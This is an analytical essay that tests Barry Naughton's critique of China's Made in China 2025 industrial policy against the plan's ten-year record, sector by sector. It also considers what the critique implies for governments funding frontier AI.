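# Made in China 2025 and publicly funded frontier AI: what Barry Naughton's critique says about whether state technology programmes pay off

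## What Made in China 2025 was, and what a public frontier AI project is

Made in China 2025 was a ten-year plan for China to lead in ten advanced manufacturing sectors. China's cabinet, the State Council, published it on 8 May 2015. China already made more goods than any other country, but in the plan the State Council judged its manufacturing "large but not strong", with weak innovation and heavy dependence on foreigners for key technologies and high-end equipment. The plan covered the first decade of a longer strategy, through which Chinese leaders want the country to lead world manufacturing by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic.

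Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that China was taking an outsized share of the risk of pioneering unproven technologies. His book *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978-2020* (2021) described the effort as a gamble whose outcome nobody yet knew. His *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025) described both enormous waste in China's support for electric cars and the competitive industry that came out of it, and he did not declare the effort a failure.

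Does the record of the ten years support Naughton's argument, and does the argument also apply to governments that pay for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time? The second question is harder, partly because artificial intelligence was not among the ten sectors.

### What counts as industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action meant to shift an economy towards chosen sectors or technologies. Economists disagree about how much the term covers. Under a broad definition, every government has an industrial policy, and the only question is whether it is a good one. Naughton prefers a narrow definition, under which a government must pick particular sectors, expect better growth from them than the market would deliver unaided, and commit real resources to them.

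The last condition excludes a good deal, including a series of automobile policies that Chinese officials issued in the 1990s. The policies called for concentrating production in three state-owned companies, but the officials had no money or instruments to bring this about, and the car industry developed regardless of their wishes. Naughton does not count the episode as even a failed industrial policy.

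He also leaves out whatever helps all sectors more or less equally. That excludes universities, as well as roads and power lines, even though China invests a larger share of its income than any other country. It also excludes the efforts of tens of thousands of local governments to attract business, since those governments compete with one another much as firms do. He thinks the excluded things did more for China's growth than any targeting of sectors, so he wants to keep them separate to avoid crediting chip subsidies with the returns on highways and engineering degrees.

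By Naughton's definition, China had no industrial policy before 2006 and has had one on an unprecedented scale since about 2010. For readers who insist on the broad definition, he restates his claim to say that China's policies as a whole worked very well, but that sectoral targeting contributed little and may have contributed nothing or even detracted from that success. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the research firm Rhodium Group wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2025, uses his definition word for word, so its findings bear directly on his argument.

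### From megaprojects to self-reliance

The turn came in 2006 with a fifteen-year science and technology programme. It included sixteen megaprojects, which were large state-funded engineering efforts to build products and systems including a passenger jet, advanced chips, nuclear reactors and the Beidou satellite navigation system. Spending was only 6 billion yuan in 2008, but it jumped to 33 billion in 2009, when the government sped up the projects as part of its stimulus in response to the global financial crisis. It then settled at 45 to 50 billion yuan a year (roughly $7 billion).

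In 2010 the government added the Strategic Emerging Industries, a programme for twenty industries in seven broad sectors, among them electric cars, solar power and biotechnology. Wen Jiabao, then premier, reasoned that great crises come before great technological breakthroughs, and that China had missed four technological revolutions since the 1700s. The programme targeted industries so new that no foreign company yet dominated them, though the planning agency also included some big machine-building sectors that were not new anywhere. Under a new funding model, the state budget was to supply only 5 to 15 per cent of the money, and the rest of the support would come through state-owned financial institutions, tax exemptions and favourable regulation.

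Reviews of that programme in 2014 and 2015 found many unrealistic targets and a great deal of wasted money. The government intervened more heavily despite this, which Naughton attributes to excitement about a new cluster of technologies. Made in China 2025 appeared in 2015 and later became part of the CPC Central Committee's *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy* (2016). Because the Communist Party leadership and the State Council issued the strategy jointly, it bound everybody, whereas one ministry's plan in China does not bind another ministry.

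Earlier plans had listed industries one by one, but the 2016 strategy rested on the belief that communications, data and artificial intelligence were together starting a technological revolution, and that China could take part from the start. Some accounts trace the shift to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Naughton accepts the match as a symbol but points out that the new policies were already under way.

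The current phase began in 2020. American tariffs and restrictions on technology sales, and then the pandemic, led Chinese leaders to see dependence on imports as a danger, and they made self-reliance in science and technology an explicit aim. *The Trajectory of China's Industrial Policies* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2023) describes a shift in the main purpose of policy from economics to security. Planners now search supply chains for parts, materials and machines that China cannot make.

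China kept its older programmes when it began newer ones, as Naughton told the commission, and it is still adding more. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. A companion plan for the electronics industry makes chips the top priority, according to Global Times's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

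### The ten sectors, the Green Book and the tools

The State Council chose these sectors in 2015:

1. next-generation information technology, including chips, communications equipment and software
2. high-end computer-controlled machine tools, and robots
3. aviation and space equipment
4. offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
5. advanced rail equipment
6. energy-saving and new energy vehicles, including electric cars
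7. electrical equipment, including solar and wind power
8. agricultural machinery
9. new materials
10. biopharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices

Artificial intelligence is not on the list, although accounts that include it are easy to find, such as PBS Frontline's *Made in China 2025* (2019). The nearest entry is the first, which covers the chips that AI runs on. The government issued a separate plan for AI in 2017.

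Most of the numbers people quote from Made in China 2025 come from the Green Book, a companion technical roadmap that an advisory body drew up in 2015. It contains more than 250 specific targets. By 2025, for example, Chinese firms were to hold 80 per cent of the home market for high-end machine tools and 70 per cent for industrial robots. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff report from a body that advises the US Congress, describes how the targets came about. Forty-eight academics and more than 400 industry experts and representatives gave technical advice, mostly based on forecasts of markets and technology. In shipbuilding and high-speed rail, the targets largely followed where the industry was already heading. In other industries, they were probably raised to fit a political goal, such as the plan's demand for 70 per cent self-sufficiency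 in core components and key materials.

Chinese officials call the Green Book non-binding, but foreign analysts generally treat it as semi-official because it is so specific and Ma Kai, then a vice premier, publicly endorsed it. The disagreement affects how to judge the plan, because a missed target is weaker evidence of failure if it was only a forecast.

The plan itself was mostly general language, which ministries and local governments turned into rules. Rhodium Group counts 445 national policy documents by the end of 2018. The main tools were:

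- subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans
- guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds modelled on venture capital
- barriers against foreign competitors
- pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology
- government purchasing

Officials often combined them. Makers of electric cars could collect subsidies only if they used Chinese-made batteries, so the same payment supported two industries and shut out foreign battery makers. Purchasing could also exclude foreign firms. Chinese airlines, most of them state-owned, have bought no foreign regional jets since deliveries of the Chinese C909 began in 2015, although the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission rates the C909 worse than comparable aircraft on range and fuel consumption.

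### Why the name disappeared

The plan was unusually public, and the publicity backfired. In March 2018 the US government published the results of a trade investigation that condemned Chinese practices, including Made in China 2025, as "unreasonable and discriminatory", and then placed tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. Xinhua, the state news agency, had used the plan's name more than 140 times in Chinese-language items in the first five months of the year. It stopped after 5 June, Reuters found later that month in *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message*. Three journalists at state outlets described orders to avoid the phrase, though two others told Reuters they had received none. In March 2019 the premier left the name out of his annual report to the legislature.

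A diplomat told Reuters at the time, "They won't stop doing it," and the policy did continue. Naughton testified that officials kept referring to the same policy as "Manufacturing Superpower" and kept producing technology roadmaps. The newer roadmaps are, if anything, more detailed about what China needs to master, but officials no longer publicise quantitative targets. As a result, the 2015 targets, despite their faults, remain the clearest measure of progress outsiders have.

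### Catching up and pioneering

Naughton's argument depends on what kind of thing a government is trying to build. Catching up means building something that others have already shown to work, as China did with the C919 passenger jet. Foreign manufacturers had been selling comparable aircraft for decades, so the risk was that Chinese engineers might not match their quality at an acceptable cost.

Pioneering means building something when nobody yet knows which technical approach will succeed. China's car policy is an example. When officials finalised the list of emerging industries in 2010, they replaced "electric vehicles" with the more cautious "new energy vehicles", which included hybrids. Made in China 2025 later backed both battery and fuel-cell cars. Naughton estimates that China supported electric vehicles for about sixteen years without knowing whether the policy would succeed.

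A single sector can involve both catching up and work at the frontier. In 2015 Chinese factories used far fewer robots than German or Japanese ones, and closing that gap was catching up. But the planners also wanted factories in which networks of robots run whole processes, a goal Germany was still pursuing under the name Industry 4.0.

The usual argument for government funding of pioneering work that private investors find too risky is that some of the benefits, called spillovers, go to people other than the investor. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that battery research for electric cars now helps the makers of humanoid robots. Spillovers should be largest for a general purpose technology, one that raises productivity across most of the economy, as electricity did. Chinese planners think communications, data and AI together form such a technology.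 They have only a general idea of what the benefits will be, which Naughton thinks is appropriate because specific applications are hard to predict, but this also makes the benefits hard to check.

### Frontier AI and four ways to fund it

Frontier AI models are general, so one model can write software, work through a mathematical problem and draft a legal letter, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. The frontier also moves, and a model can fall behind it within a year. Private companies build most of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. In a public frontier AI project, government pays a large share of the cost of building frontier AI and sets the aims. Governments can do this in four basic ways, and Chinese industrial policy has a rough precedent for each.

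A government can run its own laboratory. Officials are then responsible for the technical approach, and taxpayers bear the whole loss if it is wrong. Many of the 2006 megaprojects were run much like this, with a ministry in charge, a leading group under a vice minister, and a chief engineer to plan and supervise the research.

The government can also back a chosen firm through shares, loans or grants. To build the C919, the Chinese government created a company, COMAC, and gave shares to the Shanghai government and several state-owned enterprises, partly to settle their quarrels over who would get the project. Under this arrangement, the firm makes the engineering decisions, and the government loses its bet if a rival it passed over had the better idea.

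Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Supplying this computing power requires less judgement about who will succeed, because a state can build data centres and open them to many developers at once. In 2020 Chinese policymakers put data centres and AI on a list of "new infrastructure", along with charging stations and power lines. By the end of June 2026 the country's computing capacity for AI had reached 2,185 exaflops, or about two thousand billion billion operations a second, according to an official quoted by Xinhua in *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). That figure covers the whole country and does not show how much of the capacity the state paid for. Naughton's definition of industrial policy excludes ordinary infrastructure, but data centres reserved for AI fit it because they favour one technology.

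Finally, a government can buy results. It promises to pay for a system that does a certain job, and developers find their own money and methods, so private investors carry the risk until delivery. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, took the lead in facial recognition with the security services as what Naughton calls "a patient and generous customer". But a buyer has to know what to ask for, which is fairly simple with facial recognition and much harder with a model whose abilities nobody can predict before it exists.

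Naughton's definition covers all four if the government expects the spending to produce growth. He treats defence as a special case because its motives are mostly not economic. A government that wants frontier AI for its army or intelligence services may knowingly accept a poor economic return, and evidence about growth will then only partly settle whether the project pays off.

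## Naughton's argument, premise by premise

Naughton's 2021 book covers all of China's industrial policy, of which Made in China 2025 is one part. American news reports sometimes use the plan's name for the entire effort, which he considers imprecise but harmless. He thinks the name describes the aims of the whole effort better than "Innovation-Driven Development Strategy", because Chinese officials generally use "innovation" to mean technological upgrading. "Made in China 2025" is therefore a fair label for what he criticised, although he did not grade the plan's ten sectors individually.

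Most of the book is history. The argument about whether the policies make sense takes up only a few pages, and he does not number its steps. In order, they are:

1. China became an economic and technological power through market reforms before 2006, so its rise is no evidence for the industrial policies that came later.
2. A pioneer has no front-runner to copy and may commit to a technology that soon becomes obsolete.
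3. Japan and South Korea moved away from targeting industries as they neared the technological frontier.
4. Policy-makers do not see the future more clearly than entrepreneurs do.
5. A middle-income country has little economic reason to carry so much of the risk of pioneering.

Naughton concludes that China is making "an enormous gamble". The claim about middle-income countries goes further and is itself partly a conclusion. A gamble can be a good one, so the uncertainty of the outcome is not enough to show that China's policy is bad.

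### Growth before 2006

Naughton devotes a chapter to how little Chinese planners achieved in the decades when the economy grew fastest. In 1977 they proposed to import $6.5 billion worth of industrial plants over eight years. A year later they had raised the figure to $80 billion. They meant to pay for the plants with oil exports, but the petroleum ministry then found it could not increase them. China's foreign reserves at the time would have covered five and a half days of imports. The leadership abandoned the plan at the end of 1978. Later planners underestimated growth, expecting about 6 per cent a year for 1991 to 1995 when the economy actually grew by 12 per cent a year.

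Naughton credits China's growth to market reforms. Farmers gained the right to decide what to grow, and villages, and later city dwellers, were allowed to start businesses. The government exposed state-owned firms to competition, and their workforce shrank by more than 40 per cent between about 1996 and 2002. Some 200 million people moved from the countryside to urban jobs. Selling state housing to its occupants set off a building boom, and joining the World Trade Organization set off an export boom. By 2005 China exported more high-tech goods than the United States, and firms with foreign investment made 88 per cent of them. Meanwhile the government had almost stopped favouring particular sectors. Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998 to 2003, approved no new nuclear plants and declined to restart work on a large aircraft.

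Naughton says that "none" of this success came from industrial policy and planning. That is slightly too strong even under his narrow definition, since he also describes tax incentives for chip and software makers from 2000 and support for a Chinese mobile phone standard. But he is right on his main point, that a policy that began in 2006 cannot have caused the growth that came before it.

This removes an argument for the later policies without supplying one against them. In a *Book Talk* interview, Naughton (2022) described China as turning away from something that had worked to try something that hadn't. But some of what had worked could not be repeated. Underemployed farmers can leave the land only once, and he accepts in the book that the economy was already slowing and that the slowdown led officials to intervene more. The alternative to industrial policy in 2015 was further market reform,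 which would not have brought another thirty years of very fast growth. Naughton does not estimate what it would have delivered.

### Nobody to copy

A country that is catching up has two advantages, according to Naughton. Its engineers know the technology can be built because others have built it, and they can copy existing solutions or work around them. Its planners can look at the history of richer countries to see which industries are likely to grow next. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry targeted sectors such as cars and chemicals, where demand rises faster than income in a middle-income country. Naughton and colleagues add the example of Taiwan, where planners looked for imported parts that local firms might make instead. They studied trade figures for individual products and tables of what each industry buys from the others.

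Neither method helps when nobody has built the technology yet. Naughton asks what kind of network will best manage self-driving traffic and what the factories of the future will look like. He expects the answers to take decades, and a government that commits early may pay for equipment that a better design soon replaces. One of his examples is ultra-high-voltage power lines. By 2020 the electricity company had spent billions on them, even though they could make the grid less stable and nobody had shown them to be better than existing technology.

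Chinese planners saw the lack of a front-runner as an opportunity. The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that latecomers have their best chance in new industries, because there are no established leaders to displace. Naughton recognises this reasoning in China's choice of emerging industries. Having no front-runner therefore raises both the risk of failure and the reward for success, so it does not by itself settle whether to enter.

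There is also some tension in how he describes China's position. He says there are no front-runners, but also that China leads in none of the main technologies, with small exceptions such as quantum communications, and that the United States may be ahead in all of them. These claims can both be true if "no front-runners" refers to combining the technologies. Nobody had yet joined telecommunications, sensors and artificial intelligence into a single system that runs a city or a chain of factories, but companies in Taiwan and South Korea had long since shown how to make advanced chips. His point about pioneering therefore covers only part of Made in China 2025, since much of the plan paid for catching up.

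### What Japan and South Korea show

Naughton writes that it "has generally been assumed" that both countries gave up industrial policy partly because targeting worked less well as they approached the frontier. The reasoning is that, at the frontier, it is better for many companies to try their own solutions than for a ministry to choose one. China's government instead targeted more industries as its firms became more advanced.

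This is thin evidence. He reports the assumption without testing it, and governments can drop a policy for reasons unrelated to its results. He also says that economists still disagree about whether industrial policy helped Japan or South Korea, even though it ended decades ago and the data are fairly good. If nobody knows how well targeting worked while those countries were catching up, it is hard to say that it worked less well afterwards.

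Naughton warns against treating China as another Japan. China has invested more in its chosen sectors, even relative to the size of its economy, and has given priority to emerging industries rather than ones with clear leaders. These differences make China's neighbours a poor guide to how its effort will turn out. They also mean that those neighbours offered no successful precedent for what China was attempting, which is a good reason to call the effort a gamble.

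### Who can see the future

Naughton doubts that officials can do better than markets even where markets do badly. If planners can tell that an industry will be profitable, some entrepreneurs presumably can too, and will invest without being asked. Interventions also often have unintended effects.

But a government can have a reason to spend money without special foresight. Suppose a battery company knows what a research project would discover, and that half the benefit would go to its competitors. It may not fund the project, even though the country as a whole would gain. An official who knows no more than the company could improve matters by paying part of the cost. Officials would need foresight to choose which kind of battery to support, so this premise is a strong argument against letting them choose the technology, but a much weaker one against public funding.

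Naughton thinks Chinese planners know they cannot predict which systems will win. At its most sensible, the strategy he describes is to give Chinese firms the skills to adopt the winner quickly, so that they are half a step ahead or at least not behind. This requires less foresight than picking the winner in advance. But the government also kept targeting specific products, such as industrial robots, alongside its support for general upgrading.

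### Who should carry the risk

Naughton uses China's income level to judge the gamble he has described. In 2019 the average income was 42,359 yuan per person in urban households and 16,021 yuan in rural ones. After adjusting for China's lower prices, he puts these at just over $10,000 and just under $4,000. He concludes that, from a purely economic perspective, it does not make sense for a country at this level to take "such a disproportionate part" of the risky spending on new technologies.

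Naughton leaves some of the reasoning unstated. Presumably a pioneer pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one, while a country that waits can copy what worked. And the money has more urgent uses in a country where many families live on $4,000 per person.

The obvious objection is that a country's size matters as well as its average income. Developing a technology costs roughly the same whether ten million people will use it or a billion, so a very large country can spread the cost over more people and gain more from the result. Naughton himself told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2025 that China's huge home market and broad industrial base are real advantages. China may therefore have better economic reasons to pioneer than other countries with the same average income. But it has committed so much of its economy that the burden is still substantial.

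The phrase "purely economic" also limits the claim. Naughton immediately adds that policy-makers have other considerations in mind, and those have since become more important. Naughton and colleagues cite former vice premier Liu He's maxim that whichever country masters the new technologies will become the dominant power. A leader who believes this could accept every figure about household income and still go ahead. For that leader, the economic case would show what security costs, but not that the cost is too high.

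### Technological, economic and international risk

Naughton identifies three kinds of risk. One is technological risk, the danger of paying for a second-best technology that turns out to be expensive and quickly becomes obsolete.

The economic risk comes from how the government attracts investors. It subsidises tens of thousands of uncoordinated investments in perhaps a hundred related sectors. Investors believe it will cover their losses, so they take bigger risks, a problem known as moral hazard. Naughton traces much of the problem to the design of the guidance funds. He thinks it could end in an acute crisis, in which credit suddenly dries up and investments that depend on one another fail together. It could also become a chronic problem, in which the government is unwilling to close bad projects and they tie up money and workers for years. He expected these dangers to be real over three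 to ten years.

Naughton's January 2025 interview with The Wire China, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *China's Economic Situation* (2025), provides some evidence of the habit that would produce the chronic version. He said that Xi Jinping keeps refinancing debts and adding funds so that nobody fails, without resolving the underlying problems. But he was talking about Chinese debt in general, not losses on technology.

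International risk is the danger that other countries will retaliate. Trade rules restrict subsidies for exports, but China is so large that it can subsidise firms producing for the home market, and those firms can export later. Naughton thought that other governments would not accept this for long and that some backlash was inevitable, although he described parts of the American response as rash and contrary to international law. In 2022 he added that the world economy would become less efficient as regions adopted their own self-sufficiency policies.

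The risks are partly independent. Officials could back the right technology and still cause a debt crisis by financing too many factories. Success does not remove the international risk and may increase it, because foreign governments have more reason to react to a subsidised industry that wins customers than to one that fails.

### The premise he grants to the other side

Naughton's main point in favour of the policy is that the spillovers could be large enough to justify the expense if communications, data and artificial intelligence do form a general purpose technology. He quotes the economists Howard Pack and Kamal Saggi, who described such a technology as the ideal but rarely attained goal of industrial policy. He also thinks China's current methods are less harmful than its old administrative controls, because tax breaks and investment funds distort the economy less than direct orders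 do.

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let C be the extra cost to China of pioneering instead of following, p the chance that the effort succeeds, and B the extra benefit to China if it does. On average, the gamble pays if

p × B > C

The lack of a front-runner raises C and lowers p. Officials have no special foresight, so p falls further if they insist on choosing the technology themselves. But neither point limits B. If the chance of success is one in ten, the benefit has to be more than ten times the cost. That would be a remarkable result for a new machine tool, but perhaps not for something comparable to electricity. Naughton does not use this formula, but he similarly argues that the justification must lie almost entirely in whether the new technologies reinforce one another enough to justify subsidising early adopters.

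He gives reasons to be cautious about B. Confidence in a technological revolution could be wishful thinking. General purpose technologies have taken decades to spread, often with effects that few people anticipated. Timing is also a problem, because if bad debts appear within three to ten years and the benefits take decades, even a good gamble will look like a mistake for a long time.

B also includes only what China gains by going early. Naughton repeatedly says that China would have become a technological power over the next decade or two without the extra push. If Chinese firms could have adopted the same technologies a few years later, after others had made the early mistakes, China would have gained much of the benefit anyway. Supporters of the policy therefore have to show both that the benefits are large and that a country that waits would miss many of them.

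Naughton's conclusion that the policy is a gamble follows from his premises, since China spent a great deal on something with no clear precedent and nobody could know the result. His further claim, that the spending makes no economic sense for a country at China's income level, follows only if B is small or China could have got most of it by waiting. He finds both possibilities plausible but establishes neither. Elsewhere in the book he writes that believing in the revolution is "a matter of faith", but that if that faith is warranted, China's new institutions might succeed despite their flaws.

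### What he left open

Naughton firmly asserts that industrial policy did not cause China's rise and that the government is spending enormous sums that might never pay off. He also asserts that the effort will be very hard to reverse, because officials have built it into so many plans and enforce a consensus around it.

Naughton is much less definite about results. He writes that the policies might succeed, prove disastrous or fall somewhere in between. Judging them would require knowing what they cost, how far they changed the economy and what return the money earned, and in 2021 he thought the data were too poor to establish any of these. In 2022 he remarked that "gambles don't always fail" and predicted that China would certainly succeed in some areas but would probably waste more money than it successfully invested.

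### What the 2025 testimony changed

By February 2025, more evidence was available. Michael Kuiken, who co-chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), opened it by saying that China seemed to have delivered "in spades". Naughton asked for a balanced view and supported it with cases.

Naughton's main example of success is electric cars. The government wasted tens of billions of dollars on them over a decade, and its early subsidies to manufacturers were expensive and not very effective. Officials later paid buyers as well, and required sellers to meet technical standards to receive support. He thinks the government persisted because the cars promised a new export industry, less dependence on imported oil and cleaner air in the cities.

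This persistence eventually succeeded, which weakens the argument from foresight. Patience partly made up for the officials not knowing what would work. But Naughton picked this case after it had succeeded, so it cannot show how often patience works. He also did not compare the industry's benefits with its costs, and he gave private entrepreneurs most of the credit for the technical solutions. He said the same of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which he described as an independent private firm with commercial and individual motives. In these cases, the government contributed by investing in people and providing a stable environment.

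Naughton also said that China's greatest successes, including batteries and solar panels, came in industries that many firms could enter, while it repeatedly failed to create large national champions in semiconductors, where small firms could not easily enter and the state had to build new companies. This makes his general doubt about officials more precise, because a government can support an industry with dozens of competing companies without knowing which will win, but has to choose well when there is room for only one or two. He mentioned the space programme as a possible exception because this state-run effort had met most of its long-range targets, but its secrecy made him unwilling to generalise from it.

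Naughton was more critical of recent policy. Since about 2021 officials had relied more on organising research themselves, and had pushed companies, universities and suppliers into partnerships they might not have chosen. He thought this would probably be less efficient and cause substantial waste, but acknowledged that nobody had yet been able to assess it. He had earlier called the outcome for the economy as a whole unknown, but he told the commission that China's state-led model imposes huge costs and that the pursuit of self-sufficiency will lower productivity for the foreseeable future. He did not estimate by how much.

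Naughton recommended that the United States keep investing in a limited number of technologies critical to national security and keep trading for the rest. He said that trying to make everything at home would repeat China's mistake, but he did not advise leaving frontier technology to the market.

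## What counts as success, and which sectors reached it

When Kuiken said that China had delivered "in spades", he was talking about what its factories can now make. Naughton was also asking what that had cost. Both could be right, because people apply at least four different tests of success to Made in China 2025:

1. Did China meet the plan's targets?
2. Do Chinese firms lead the world?
3. Did the programme cause the result? Economists use the word additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme.
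4. Was the result worth what it cost?

An industry can pass one test and fail another. Chinese wind turbine makers already had over 95 per cent of their home market in 2015, so they had exceeded the plan's 80 per cent target for renewable power equipment before the plan could have had any effect. The drone maker DJI has almost 70 per cent of the world market, although the Green Book set only vague goals for drones. Chinese electric car companies beat their targets and lead the world, but most of them lose money.

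Published scorecards deal almost entirely with targets and leadership. Cause and cost call for other kinds of evidence.

### How the scorecards reached different grades

*Made in China 2025: China meets most targets in manufacturing plan* (2024), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, gives one of the most favourable counts. The newspaper's reporters compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources, and found that China had met over 86 per cent of them. Many of the goals were simply to make a certain product. Chinese companies can now build lidar, the laser sensors that help cars map their surroundings, and a hospital scanner whose magnetic field is 70 per cent stronger than planned. The percentage counts every goal equally, so an airliner has no more weight than a solid-state drive.

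Other estimates of the share of targets met vary widely. An expert quoted in the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business's *Looking at a decade of China's self-sufficiency drive* puts it at 60 to 70 per cent. Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing, put it at 96 per cent at a conference in 2025, according to BYU Political Review's *Made in China 2025: A Decade That Redefined Global Power*. Evidently, what counts as meeting a target is open to interpretation.

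The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was stricter, looking mainly at market shares and how much Chinese firms make for themselves, along with some technical milestones. It concluded that China had broadly succeeded in half the sectors: new energy vehicles, electrical equipment, medicine, ships and space. Of the 40 targets in its tables, it marks 14 as met, 19 as missed, 5 as mixed and 2 as unclear. Part of the gap between this result and the 86 per cent figure comes from the choice of targets, since aviation and chips alone account for ten of the misses. Market-share targets are also harder to meet than product targets, because a company has to make the product and then win customers from existing sellers.

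The sector grades involve judgement too. The Commission counts shipbuilding, which met one target and had mixed results on two, as a success, but not rail, which met one target and missed one. It also grades aviation and space separately, although the plan treated them as one sector, so its five successes are four of the plan's sectors and part of another.

The State Council's plan set national targets separate from those in the Green Book. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, a business group, checked them in *Made in China 2025: The Cost of Technological Leadership* (2025) and found that China had met most of the targets the Chamber could measure. Manufacturers spent 1.71 per cent of their revenue on research and development in 2023, just above the target of 1.68. But the share of industrial solid waste that China reuses fell from 65 per cent in 2015 to 57 per cent in 2022,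 although the plan called for it to rise towards 79. The research target was also modest by international standards, as Rhodium Group puts the equivalent figure for American manufacturers at 5.1 per cent.

For its main scorecard, the chamber used desk research and its members' experience to rate each sector on a scale from dependence to technological leadership, without considering targets. It found leadership in three of the ten sectors. The University of Jena's *Made in China 2025: Wo steht China?* lists these as ships, rail and new energy vehicles. The Commission's summary of the chamber's report lists electrical equipment instead of rail, but the chamber's slides of September 2025 also put rail among the most advanced sectors. The survey behind the ratings had few respondents in some sectors, with only four companies answering in farm machinery.

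Bloomberg's analysts chose 13 technologies in 2024 and assessed China's position in each. They found it leading in five, competitive in seven and short of its goals in commercial aircraft. One of the five was drones, but Xataka On's *Made in China 2025 Is Coming to Fruition* shows that Bloomberg's table has China leading the world in drones as early as 2015. China therefore did not gain all five leads during the plan.

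Rhodium Group used four measures: dependence on imports, dependence on foreign companies, global competitiveness and technological leadership. The first two can differ widely. In 2022 foreign companies had about 80 per cent of the Chinese market for CT scanners, but imports met only about 40 per cent of demand because foreign companies made many of the scanners in China. Whether China is self-sufficient in CT scanners therefore depends on whether those locally made foreign scanners count. The Green Book used both definitions, and one executive told Rhodium that officials had "quietly told" companies that local production could count. By these measures, China did best at replacing imports and less well at replacing foreign companies.

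Three more reviews graded the sectors in words. *The World China Made* (2024), from the Office of Senator Rubio, assessed the global competitiveness of Chinese industry. The Wire China, a news magazine, gave simple verdicts in *Grading Day* (2025). In *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible* (2025), Andreas Mischer of MERICS, a German research institute on China, sorted the sectors by degree of success.

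| Sector | The Commission | Mischer | The Wire China | Office of Senator Rubio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Missed (chips only) | Moderate | Failure | Substantial progress |
| Machine tools and robots | Mostly missed | Limited | Success | Substantial progress |
| Aviation and space | Aircraft missed, space met | Limited | Failure | Substantial progress |
| Ships | Met | Moderate | Success | World leader |
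| Rail | Mixed | Strong | Success | World leader |
| New energy vehicles | Met | Strong | Success | World leader |
| Electrical equipment | Met | Strong | Success | World leader |
| Agricultural machinery | Mostly missed | Moderate | Undecided | Neither |
| New materials | Unclear | Moderate | Undecided | Substantial progress |
| Medicine and medical devices | Met | Moderate | Success | Substantial progress |

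Only two sectors, new energy vehicles and electrical equipment, get the top rating in all four assessments. The widest disagreement is over machine tools and robots, which The Wire China calls a success and Mischer puts in his lowest group. The Wire China pointed to the large number of robots installed in Chinese factories, while Mischer looked at who had made them.

Any single grade also obscures a lot of variation. Scott Kennedy, in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, which draws on his 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes China's progress as "enormous yet uneven", including within individual industries. The figures for each sector support this. Most of them end in 2024 or early 2025, so they are late but not final results.

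### Electric vehicles and electrical equipment

The plan called for Chinese companies to sell 3 million new energy vehicles in 2025. They sold 3.5 million in 2021. In 2024 they sold more than 10 million electric vehicles, nearly two-thirds of the world total, according to The Economist's *"Made in China 2025" has been a success, but at what cost?* (2025). BYD, the largest of them, sold 69,222 new energy vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024.

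Chinese brands were also supposed to reach 80 per cent of the home market for these vehicles. The Commission puts their 2024 share at about 91 per cent, and Mischer and the European chamber both put it at 90 per cent. Rhodium's figure of almost 52 per cent for 2023 is an outlier, too low for one year's growth to explain the difference.

Planners badly underestimated electric cars, even though the government had been supporting them since 2007. The Wire China points out that many of the planners' numerical targets for cars concerned combustion engines, such as targets for fuel consumption. The electric car industry beat its ten-year target four years early, which is a success for the industry but also a sign of poor forecasting. In combustion cars, foreign manufacturers had been established for decades and still held around 60 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024.

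In electrical equipment, the largest gains during the plan were in solar power, though their size depends on which starting point is used. The Commission says that China had 47 per cent of world solar manufacturing in 2015 and now has at least 80 per cent at every stage of the supply chain. The Economist says that China made 65 per cent of the world's solar panels in 2015 and makes about 90 per cent now. It gives 47 per cent as China's 2015 share for batteries, and about 70 per cent as its share now.

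Results in power transmission were less uniform. Chinese companies have only 30 to 40 per cent of their home market for high-end transformers, but have built about 90 per cent of the world's ultra-high-voltage lines. Naughton questioned the spending on those lines. China's share of the market doesn't show whether they were a good idea, especially since China is the main customer.

### Ships and trains

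China built 53 per cent of the world's ships by tonnage in 2024, up from 36 per cent in 2015 and 5 per cent in 1999. The Wire China found that the capacity of the ships China delivered increased by only 15 per cent between 2015 and 2024. China's share also rose in that period because the world had too many shipyards in the mid-2010s and other countries closed theirs.

The plan's main target, half the world market for high-tech vessels, was harder to reach. In 2024 Chinese yards won 48 per cent of new orders for liquefied petroleum gas tankers, but only 38 per cent for liquefied natural gas carriers, which are harder to build. Their share for natural gas carriers has still risen a long way from 2017, when Rhodium puts it at 7 per cent. The yards still buy many of the parts abroad. The Green Book's target was for 80 per cent of key equipment to be Chinese, and estimates of the actual share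 range from 40 to 60 per cent.

Rail is the best example of a sector that led the world but missed its target. The state-owned manufacturer CRRC held half the world market for rolling stock in 2022, according to Mischer. The Green Book wanted Chinese train makers to earn 40 per cent of their sales abroad by 2025, but they earned about 16 per cent. Both figures can be right because so much of the world's demand is in China. The country more than doubled its high-speed network between 2015 and 2023, accounting for almost all of the global expansion. Chinese rail exports fell from $5.4 billion to $3.8 billion.

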